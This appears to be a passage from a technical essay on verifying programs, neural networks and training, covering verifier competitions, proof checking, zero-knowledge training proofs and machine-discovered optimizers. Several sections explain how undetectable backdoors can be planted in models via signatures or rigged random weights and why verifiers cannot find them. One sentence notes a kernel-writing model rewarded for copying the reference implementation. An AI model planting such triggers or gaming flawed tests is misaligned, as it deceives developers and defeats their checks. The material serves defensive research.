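A theorem about a program describes how it behaves on a mathematical model of a machine. According to the Ethereum Foundation, relying on a Lean proof about SP1, a system that produces evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly, requires trusting the official description of RISC-V, the tools that translate that description and SP1's own code into Lean, and any processing of the code afterwards. Running a Lean program also requires trusting Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

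That last assumption failed in a compression library that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. The library's main theorem was only a few lines long. A blogger at kirancodes.me ran 105 million fuzz tests on the library and found two bugs, neither of which contradicted a theorem. One let an input halt the program, and no specification ruled this out. The other was an overflow in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and lay outside the proof. Zellic and Google DeepMind avoid this gap by working on the finished machine code. Leip argues that this also leaves less to trust, since the compiler no longer has to be correct.

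A model of the processor can also be wrong. The company Cryspen publishes formally verified cryptographic code, part of which calls special processor instructions through a thin layer of ordinary code. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports that a bug in this layer made the verified library produce wrong outputs. Symbolic Software, a harsh critic of Cryspen, objects that the boundary between the layer and the library means nothing to users whose data was affected. A week later, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan wrote that the company had begun revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely (Bhargavan (2026), *The strengths and limits of formal verification*). This helps buyers who read the documentation but doesn't extend the proof to more code.

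Finally, the chip may not work as specified. In 1994, Intel's Pentium was found to get some divisions wrong. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, it returned about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. A program that used division could have had a valid proof and still printed the wrong number. Ordinary tests on the real machine are the only protection against such faults, which is one reason to run them even on a fully verified program.

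### How much people still have to read

An unreadable proof can be trusted if people can read its statement and have good reason to trust what lies beneath it. The length of the statement varies enormously:

| Theorem | Machine-written lines | What people have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | A few lines, in terms that Mathlib already defines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 in the files that the statement alone depends on | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
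| Security of Signal's code | About 6.5 million | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model |

Stating the Hodge conjecture, which is still open, takes over 10,000 lines of Lean because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the concepts it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated briefly because mathematicians have already written and examined the definitions it needs.

Signal's 26,000 lines are only a 250th of the proof, but they still take a long time to read. In a study by Tufano and colleagues, developers found about half of the planted problems in programs of at most 528 lines, and there is little reason to think that people read specifications much better. Part of the text describes the processor, however, and other projects can reuse it. If many people depend on the same description, they can share the work of examining and testing it, and a mistake that one of them finds gets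 corrected for everyone.

A developer deciding whether to accept a single kernel has much less to read, just the reference implementation and a line stating that the kernel must match it. Someone else may already have vetted the underlying machine model.

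## What can be proved about learned weights

Learned weights have one theoretical advantage over programs because a feed-forward network always halts, so undecidability is not a problem. After training, the network is a finite formula. If it uses only weighted sums and ReLUs, and its inputs stay within known bounds, a computer can in principle settle any question expressed as linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs. In practice, the computation may take far too long, and nobody can write the inequalities for most of what people want from a network.

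### A proof by cases

Take a network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

*f* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

Suppose the developer wants to prove that *f* is never negative. The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the ranges are [0, 2] and [0, 1], so *f* lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. For *f* to reach −1, the sum would have to be 0 while the difference was 1, which is impossible. Range-tracking does not rule this case out because it does not account for both units sharing the same inputs.

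Splitting into cases fixes this. The first ReLU never changes anything, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative. The second depends on which input is larger:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *f* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 0 and 2.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the second unit outputs 0 and *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which also lies between 0 and 2.

So the true range is [0, 2], and *f* is never negative. The same method works for any ReLU network. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and standard methods find its extremes quickly. But with *n* units that could be either on or off, there may be 2^*n* cases to check.

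*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but a method that could always quickly find one or show that none exists could also be used to solve many other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. In 3-SAT, the solver looks for truth values that satisfy every clause in a list. One clause might be "*A* or not *B* or *C*". Let the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) then outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Adding up one such unit per clause gives a total that is zero exactly when every clause holds. To exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1, two more units per input compute ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1), which is zero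 when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Adding these differences gives a second total. Deciding whether both totals can be zero at once is therefore the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, uses 100 networks of this kind as a test, each encoding a puzzle with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools got all 100 right in the 2026 round. NP-completeness limits what a verifier can do in the worst case, but many real questions are much easier.

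### Bound first, split later

Reluplex adapts a standard method for solving linear inequalities. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent, corrects the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit into cases only when necessary.

The leading tool today, α,β-CROWN, begins with better bounds. Instead of a range, it keeps a linear formula above and below each quantity. In the example, the input *z* to the second ReLU lies between −1 and 1, and over that range ReLU(*z*) never exceeds (*z* + 1)/2. Therefore

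*f* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = *x*₁/2 + 3*x*₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

This is closer to the true value than −1, without any splitting. For the line below a ReLU, any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, and the tool adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) to tighten the result. If the bound isn't good enough, the tool splits one unit into its on and off cases, adds the on or off condition to the calculation (the β), and bounds each half again. It stops work on a half as soon as the bound proves the claim there. One split is enough for the example. On a larger network, a good bound may prove the claim for billions of cases at once.

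### What verifiers proved in 2026

The 2026 competition had 3,618 questions about 553 networks. Each question consisted of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit of between 20 seconds and about an hour. Tools had to prove that the condition held for every input in the range or find an input that broke it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

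| Network | Weights | What the tool tries to prove | α,β-CROWN's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule over a range of flight situations | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state of the system | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when pixels change slightly | 18 proved |
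| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when every colour value shifts by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 proved, 77 undecided |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In some of the VGG-16 questions, only one pixel can change, so most ReLUs stay either on or off and few cases remain to check. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer weights, but all 3,072 colour values can vary, and the designers had removed the images that a simpler method could already verify.

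Tools for verifying a fixed network have improved quickly. When researchers first checked ACAS Xu, individual questions took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each question.

ACAS Xu has five inputs and the controllers have at most six, so a tool can cover much or all of the input space. Nearly all proofs about image networks concern small changes to one given picture. Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the networks that the competition drew on labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% α,β-CROWN can prove that the label stays right when every colour value shifts by up to 2 levels out of 255. A network of the same design trained for shifts of up to 8 levels labels 57.2% correctly, and the label is proved to stay right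 under those shifts for 35.5%. These proofs also start from a picture that someone has already labelled, so they don't show whether the network will label a new picture correctly.

### How far this is from honesty

The competition problems most closely related to honesty involve chatbots that must disclose that they aren't human. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers collected rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box around their number lists. The verifiers then had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 claims in this benchmark, which also covers medical questions, and refuted the other 662.

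Even a successful proof covers only the points inside the box, and a new rewording may fall outside it. Some points in the box match no sentence at all, so a counterexample may be harmless. The most important limit is that the proof doesn't cover the chatbot's reply, because the network only recognises the question.

To prove that a language model is honest, a developer would need a formula that compares the model's statements with its internal conclusions about what is true, and nobody has one. There are also too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^100 texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that only queries the model may need as many queries as there are texts, unless the set of texts has a structure it can exploit. A verifier that reads the weights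 avoids this limit, but its bounds usually get looser with each of a language model's dozens of layers.

### When the verifier is wrong

The competition's organisers don't know the right answer to most questions. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample and accept it if it works. A false proof can therefore earn full marks as long as nobody finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT received the top score on the vision-transformer benchmark by claiming proofs for all 200 questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This score is weak evidence that all 200 proofs are right, because hardly any questions in that benchmark have known counterexamples and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

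*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by training networks to have counterexamples that the usual searches miss. The designers know where these counterexamples are, so they can catch a tool that claims to have proved there are none. The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. On a new version in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN still gave one wrong answer out of 60, and NeuralSAT gave eight.

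As with programs, the remedy is to have the verifier produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree of case splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. In the example above, the branch with *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ has *f* = 2*x*₂. To rule out a negative *f*, the checker multiplies the known inequality *x*₂ ≥ 0 by 2 and gets *f* ≥ 0. The checker needs only arithmetic, even if the verifier used a sophisticated search to find the proof.

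*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have built a certified checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou, and describes verifying a mature verifier directly as nearly infeasible. Ladner and colleagues mention requiring proofs only as a longer-term goal for the competition, so a developer who relies on the winning tool still has to trust its code.

A correct proof can also apply to a different network from the one in use. Developers usually train a network in PyTorch and export it to another format for the verifier, and the export can change details such as how the network pads the edges of an image. Rounding causes a similar problem, because most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the network in use rounds its results.

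*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines a network once, in Lean, and uses that definition both to run the network and to prove things about it. An outside tool in the style of α,β-CROWN can still do the search, but Lean checks its certificates against the definition. The definition can use exact numbers or a model of 32-bit arithmetic. George and colleagues also proved that, for supported networks, the procedure that computes gradients during training gives the true derivative, provided each operation's derivative rule is correct. The proofs don't cover the GPU kernels that run the network quickly. A developer could narrow that gap with kernel proofs from LARK or Volta, using each layer's definition as the reference for its kernel.

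### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Splitting into cases does not use knowledge of how a network solves its task. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to use such knowledge in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied one-layer transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list.

Suppose the list has four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy. Knowing that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it makes a shorter proof possible. One can bound how much more the network attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs, then show that the difference is large enough for it to copy the right number.

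*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives the general form, in which a program *V*(*θ*, *E*) takes the weights *θ* and an explanation *E* and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A poor explanation leads to a low guarantee or a long computation, but never to a false guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that understanding a network better led to shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the guarantee could be used to grade the explanation.

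The main obstacle was "structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every weight, and the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is left unexplained. One unexplained remainder may be small, but a proof that involves several has to add up their worst cases, and the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful.

Later work has stayed with small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations, such as reorderings of five objects. Its new explanation gave higher guarantees with shorter proofs than the earlier ones. Five objects have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 pairs, so a computer could easily have checked every pair. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the bottleneck for larger models is that people write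 these proofs by hand. Language models that write millions of lines of Lean may remove that bottleneck, but they won't shrink the unexplained remainders.

A guarantee about accuracy would also not rule out backdoors. Even if a proof shows that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs, the inputs that trigger a backdoor could all be among the other 5%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

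Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two versions of a theorem that limits any inspector's ability to detect backdoors. The versions differ in what the inspector can see.

In one version, the inspector can only run the network. The attacker uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message but anyone can check. The attacker gives an ordinary network an extra part that checks whether some of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if it is, changes the output. Finding an input on which the altered and original networks disagree would mean forging a signature, so no feasible amount of testing will find such an input if the signature scheme is secure. This works for any machine-learning model, although someone who reads the weights might notice the extra part.

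In the other version, the inspector sees everything, including the weights and the training data. This version applies to particular training methods that set the first layer's weights at random and train only what comes after. The attacker draws the "random" weights with a hidden pattern that serves as a key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish these weights from ones drawn without the pattern. The attack works even if the attacker has to follow a prescribed training algorithm on prescribed data, as long as they control the random numbers.

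The theorem also limits verifiers. Suppose the hidden trigger is a change small enough that a stability proof has to cover it. A sound verifier then can't certify the backdoored network. If it quickly certified the honest twin, it would efficiently distinguish the two networks, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore fail on the honest network as well, either by running out of time or by returning no verdict. The verifier is still sound, but the developer has to reject good networks along with bad ones.

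This doesn't show that such a backdoor can be hidden in every network. The version that defeats a full inspection covers special training methods, whereas training the largest language models adjusts all their weights. Signature checks can also be hidden in programs, but a proof that a kernel matches its reference rules them out. Most networks have no reference, so they can't be checked this way.

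Two later results give the developer some options. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a developer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose, for example, that the true function is linear, so that *F*(*x*) = *F*(*x* + *r*) − *F*(*r*) for every *r*, and that the inputs wrap around as they do in a finite field. An attacker's network computes *F* correctly on 99% of inputs and incorrectly on the rest. Instead of running the network on *x*, the developer picks a random *r*, runs the network on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own, whatever trigger *x* contained, so the chance that the network is wrong on either one is at most 2%. Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts lowers the chance of error to about 0.1%.

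The defence doesn't require looking inside the network, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker hid the backdoor. But the defence relies on an identity that the true answers satisfy, and nobody knows a comparable identity for good code or good medical advice.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a network only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, can learn it by running the same training. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the network cannot learn it either, and the attack fails. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but had a trigger the defender could not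 learn.

The developer in Bulut's study, who received new weights from a contractor, faces two possible attackers. Kaneko's limit applies to a stranger who slipped bad examples into the contractor's data without tailoring the inputs to a secret key. It doesn't apply to a dishonest contractor, because the contractor can choose the random numbers or write to the weights directly. Even against the stranger, the developer needs inputs that contain the trigger, and usually has none until something has already gone wrong.

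### Comparing the weights before and after

The developer could try to verify the change instead of the whole network. The competition's specification language now lets a question refer to several networks, so the developer can ask whether the outputs of the old and new networks ever differ by more than a given amount.

For a small network and a small change, this is easy. Suppose further training changes the second unit in the earlier example from ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) to ReLU(*x*₁ − 1.1*x*₂). A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers, so the outputs of the old and new networks differ by at most 0.1*x*₂, which is never more than 0.1. This holds for every allowed input, including those the developer would not think to test.

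In a deep network, each layer can enlarge differences in its input. If every layer could at most double a difference, the bound after 30 layers would be about a billion times the original difference. The actual difference is usually far smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

Better bounds won't solve a more basic problem, which is that nobody can write down exactly which answers a weight update should change. A new kernel should give the same answers as the old one, but further training is meant to change some of the network's answers and leave the rest alone. Without an exact specification of the intended changes, a comparison can only point to suspicious changes, as Bulut's one-page summary did.

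### Proving that the declared training took place

The contractor could instead prove how they produced the weights. They first publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and the weights without revealing them. They then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others, without disclosing the data or the weights, that running the declared training algorithm on the committed data gives the committed weights. The algorithm itself has to be public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes.

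A system called Kaizen does this one training step at a time. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains how Kaizen keeps the proof short. The proof for each step also shows that the contractor had a valid proof for the step before, so the last proof covers the whole run.

Proving training is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites 882 seconds per step for Kaizen on an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days, although anyone could check the proof in a fraction of a second. Proving times vary a lot between systems, and *zkDL* (2023) reports under a second per step for a simpler network of about the same size. Language models are at least a hundred times larger and train for many more steps.

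Repeating the training takes an auditor much less computation. But different GPUs round differently, so an honest rerun can diverge from the original. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to control this, which took about 6 seconds per step for a comparable image network. However, the auditor needs access to the data and enough hardware to train the model again.

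Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model scores, not how it was trained. The contractor commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the contractor can't tune the model to those texts. The contractor then proves what the committed model scores on them. The method can also show that new weights score better than an earlier committed version. Liang and colleagues estimate that each proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They calculated these times by adding up separate measurements of the model's operations on a 512-token text. The proof makes the test result trustworthy, but the test can still miss a backdoor.

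A proof of the whole training run is stronger in one respect, because it stops a contractor from editing the weights afterwards or secretly adding data. It doesn't show that the data was clean. If a stranger had poisoned the contractor's examples, honest training on them would install a backdoor, and the proof would still be valid. Fixing the algorithm and the data isn't enough either, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues planted a backdoor through the random numbers alone. The auditor would have to supply the random numbers after the contractor has committed to everything else.

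## Discovered optimizers and the weights they train

A proof of training can show that a contractor ran the declared training algorithm, but it doesn't assess the algorithm itself. Automated searches now discover training algorithms too. These algorithms are programs short enough to read and check, but nobody has verified the networks they train.

### How a search found Lion

The best-known machine-discovered optimizer is Lion. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was found with an evolutionary search over programs that did not use a language model. The search started from AdamW, the standard hand-designed optimizer, and kept a population of 1,000 programs. Each program's score depended on how well a small network performed after the program had trained it for up to 20 minutes. In each cycle, the search picked two programs at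 random, copied the higher-scoring one, changed the copy by inserting, deleting or altering one statement, and discarded the oldest program.

One search ran for about three days on 100 of Google's TPU chips and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. When Chen and colleagues tried two million random programs instead, the best was still much worse than AdamW.

A program that trains small networks well may train large ones badly. As a search went on, scores on the small tasks kept rising, but the new programs began to do worse on a task about 500 times larger. In half of 50 searches, this happened early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then 100 times larger, and kept only those that beat the baseline each time. The intended training runs could still be much larger than these tests, at more than 10,000 times the size of the search tasks.

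### From 21 statements to six

The winning program had 21 statements. Some couldn't affect the output, such as one that subtracted a variable from itself, and an automatic analysis removed them. Chen and colleagues then reduced the remaining dozen to six by hand. They made four kinds of change, with different justifications:

- They deleted a hyperbolic cosine because the next step overwrote its result before anything used it. This is an exact simplification.
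- Three statements squared a number, took the square root, and divided the original number by the result. This gives the number's sign, so one sign function replaced all three. The two versions differ only at zero (rounding aside), where the old one divides 0 by 0.
- They removed a step that scaled down large gradients and another that applied an arcsine, because the trained networks were no worse without them. This justification is purely experimental.
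- They merged two averaging steps, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.109, into one with a constant of 0.99. The exact product is 0.998. The discovered program therefore averaged gradients over roughly 560 steps, whereas Lion averages them over about 100.

An equivalence checker would reject Lion as a replacement for the discovered program. The difference does little harm here, because Chen and colleagues tested Lion itself on many large tasks. But removing the limit on large gradients may matter in cases those tests didn't include. If a corrupted batch of data produces a gradient 1,000 times the usual size, that gradient can outweigh all the others combined in Lion's average for about 200 steps, unless the developer limits gradients elsewhere.

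For each weight θ, Lion keeps a running average *m* of past gradients. Given a new gradient *g*, it does the following:

1. *u* = sign(β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*)
2. θ ← θ − η(*u* + λθ)
3. *m* ← β₂*m* + (1 − β₂)*g*

The learning rate η sets the step size, and the weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero. By default β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. Suppose *m* = 0.5 and *g* = −2. Then the blended gradient is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25, which is positive, so *u* = 1. If θ = 3, η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the weight falls by 0.0001 × (1 + 0.3) = 0.00013. A blended gradient of 250 would produce the same step, because only its sign affects the update.

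### A bound on every weight

One can prove something about every network that Lion trains. If a weight starts within 1/λ of zero and ηλ is at most 1, the weight never leaves that range. The second line of the rule is the same as

θ_new = (1 − ηλ)θ − η*u*.

Since *u* is −1, 0 or 1, and 1 − ηλ isn't negative,

|θ_new| ≤ (1 − ηλ)|θ| + η ≤ (1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ − η + η = 1/λ.

The same argument applies at every later step. It requires exact arithmetic and gradients that are ordinary numbers, but it doesn't depend on where the gradients come from, so the bound holds for any data, including data an attacker has chosen.

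If λ = 0.1, every weight stays between −10 and 10. This rules out almost no behaviour that anyone worries about, because a large enough network with weights in [−1, 1] can compute any logical test, including whether a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) computes *a* AND *b*, and 1 − *a* computes NOT *a*. Any logical test can be built by combining these units.

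The bound can be even looser in practice. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for a language model with 7.5 billion weights, which gives a range of −100 to 100. That run had about 100,000 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.0001, so a weight that started at zero couldn't have moved further than about 10 anyway.

Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's weights as a matrix, and the same argument bounds how much the matrix can stretch its input. This bound is more useful to a verifier than a limit on single weights. But with λ = 0.1, each layer could still enlarge a small difference in its input tenfold, and even doubling at each layer makes a verifier's bounds useless in a deep network. *LionMuon* (2026) presents a hybrid that alternates between Lion's update rule and Muon's.

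### Correct code, convergence and behaviour

A developer who wants to accept a new optimizer might try to verify any of three things:

1. The code implements the formula.
2. The formula converges, under stated assumptions.
3. The trained network behaves as people want.

The first is an ordinary program-checking problem, and a fairly easy one because the program is six lines of arithmetic, but the specification still needs care. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (Jiang and Zhang, 2025) defines β₁ and β₂ the other way round, as the share given to the new gradient. Using its formula with the usual values of 0.9 and 0.99 would produce an optimizer that keeps almost nothing from earlier steps, even though a proof that the code matched the formula would be valid.

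Several groups have worked on the second. Dong, Li and Lin (2024), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION*, prove that for a network with *d* weights trained for *K* steps, the average size of the gradient is at most a constant times

√*d* / *K*^(1/4),

where size means the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's *d* entries. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps. In its dependence on *K*, the rate matches the best that any method can guarantee under the same assumptions.

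The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly as the weights change, that the gradients measured on batches of data are right on average, and that their noise has limited variance. ReLU networks don't fully satisfy the smoothness assumption, because a ReLU's slope jumps at zero. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) weakens the variance assumption, proving convergence even when extreme gradients are too common for the variance to be finite.

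The result also requires weak weight decay. Jiang and Zhang, who prove the same rate, require λ to be at most 1/(2η*K*). The 7.5-billion-weight language model meets this condition, with a λ of 0.01 against a limit of 0.05. But for one of their image classifiers Chen and colleagues used λ = 10, nearly 200 times the limit. For strong weight decay, a second theorem by Dong and colleagues shows that Lion approaches a point where each weight either has a gradient of zero or is at the edge of its range with the gradient pushing it outwards. Both theorems assume a constant learning rate, whereas real runs usually vary it.

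*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) analyzes a family of optimizers that includes Lion. It argues that, in the limit of very small steps, a combination of the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the weights and the running averages never rises, although the loss itself may.

These results help someone choose an optimizer, since they make it less likely that training will never converge. But they only show that training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. The network may still perform poorly at that point.

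Proofs of the first two things can't establish the third, because they apply to every loss function that meets their assumptions. If someone adds training examples that teach a backdoor, the new loss function can still meet those assumptions. Training then still approaches a point where the loss is flat, and everything the theorem guarantees is also true of the backdoored network. A guarantee that excluded the backdoor would have to depend on the data and on a specification of the wanted behaviour, and such a specification usually doesn't exist.

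Clean training data isn't enough either. For example, a model might output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₂ is 1 if the input contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. A developer downloads the model with a harmful value of *w*₂ and trains it further on data that never contains the trigger. The gradient for *w*₂ and Lion's sign term are then always zero, so only weight decay changes *w*₂, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step. With the settings of the large language model, at least 90% of the harmful value would remain after 100,000 steps. With those of the image classifier, less than 1% would remain after 5,000 steps at the full learning rate. The same correct optimizer can preserve a backdoor or erase it, depending on one setting. In a real network, most weights affect many inputs, so the outcome is much harder to predict.

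### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

There is no proof that a new training rule produces better networks, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. These are most informative when they use different tasks from the search that found the rule.

On much larger image tasks, Lion raised one classifier's accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4% and matched AdamW's results on another task with as little as a fifth of the computation. It made little difference on some other tasks. Chen and colleagues found no improvement in how well their large language models predicted text, although the models scored slightly higher on downstream tests. They also expect Lion to have no advantage when each batch has fewer than 64 examples.

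Evidence for a more recent rule is much weaker. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, evolved the formula

Δ*w* = −η(0.73 sign(*g*) + 3.63 *m*/(√*v* + ε)),

where *v* is a running average of squared gradients and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It adds a sign term like Lion's to the term that Adam uses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, it scored 7.7% higher than Adam. But the final comparison used the same three image tasks as the search, and the search had selected formulas by their accuracy on the test pictures. The networks were small and trained for only 1,000 steps. Marfinetz acknowledges that larger models, other kinds of task and a comparison with Lion are still missing.

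Other researchers have searched for rules for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The usual hand-designed rule, PPO, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. Let *r* be the action's new probability divided by its old one, and let *A* be its advantage, or how much better it turned out than expected. PPO stops pushing *r* further once it has moved a set distance from 1 in the favoured direction.

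In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) used a small neural network to set the penalty for a change, given *r* and *A*. They trained it on a single task, controlling a simulated robot called Ant. Under an existing theorem, if the penalty is never negative and both its value and its slope are zero at *r* = 1, an idealised version of training never makes the agent worse and converges to the highest possible reward. Lu and colleagues built their network so that it always met these conditions.

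They then plotted the network's response to different values of *r* and *A*, and wrote a formula that reproduces its main features:

- If *A* ≥ 0, the penalty is ReLU(*x* − 2 tanh(*x*/2)), where *x* = (*r* − 1)*A*.
- If *A* < 0, the penalty is ReLU(*y* − 0.6 tanh(*y*/0.6)), where *y* = *A* log *r*.

Near zero, tanh(*z*) is almost equal to *z*, so both penalties start flat, as the theorem requires. Unlike PPO, the second penalty also keeps the agent trying actions that look poor. For an action with *A* = −1, it lets training reduce the probability to about 56% of its old value, but pushes the probability back up if it falls below that.

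The formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation, did as well as the network it replaced. Both beat PPO on most of the simulated robots tested, using settings originally chosen for PPO. Lu and colleagues left some of the network's quirks out of the formula because including them didn't improve performance. As with Lion, experiments justified the rewriting, and nobody proved the two rules equivalent.

The theorem about reward also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what people want. When researchers trained the kernel-writing model Kevin, a flawed test rewarded copying the reference implementation. With such a test, a rule that reliably finds the highest reward may train the agent to copy.

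Google DeepMind's DiscoRL is a machine-discovered learning rule that is itself a neural network. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) trained it to determine what each agent should learn from its experience. The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified. The researchers later found that some of these relate to upcoming large rewards and to how varied the agent's actions will be. Analysis can therefore reveal part of what the rule does, but it doesn't reduce the rule to a formula that someone could check line by line.

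| Rule | Form | Tasks used in the search | New tasks | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Formula | Small networks that train in 20 minutes | Much larger image and language models | Clear gains on many image tasks, little or none on some large datasets |
| Marfinetz's rule | Formula | Three small image tasks | None | Unknown |
| Discovered Policy Optimisation | Formula based on a network | One simulated robot | Other robots | Better than PPO on most |
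| DiscoRL, first version | Neural network | 57 Atari games | Several other collections of games | Better than or competitive with the best existing rules on a number of them |

These experiments can't show whether formulas carry over better than networks, because the tasks and search methods differ. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison of neural-network rules, formulas fitted to those networks, and rules written by OpenAI's o3-mini. In the setting Lu and colleagues studied, the language model's rules did worst on the training tasks and best on new ones. Those rules were close to PPO, which probably explains both results. When a rule had to use a dozen inputs, the fitted formulas and the language model's rules both failed badly, while the neural network still worked.

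Two of the fitted formulas produced undefined numbers on new tasks. Goldie and colleagues conclude that turning a network into a formula is unlikely to improve its performance, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had suggested. They ran each search only once, and the language model's optimizers had the advantage of a learning rate tuned for each new task. Still, a developer shouldn't treat a rule's readability as evidence that it will work on new tasks.

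### What a training rule could hide

A training rule can have effects that nobody designed it to have. The rule that Lu and colleagues trained, a neural network, kept agents' actions more varied than PPO did. This effect seems to have helped, and the researchers could explain it from their plots of the rule. They confirmed it by measuring how varied the actions were during training.

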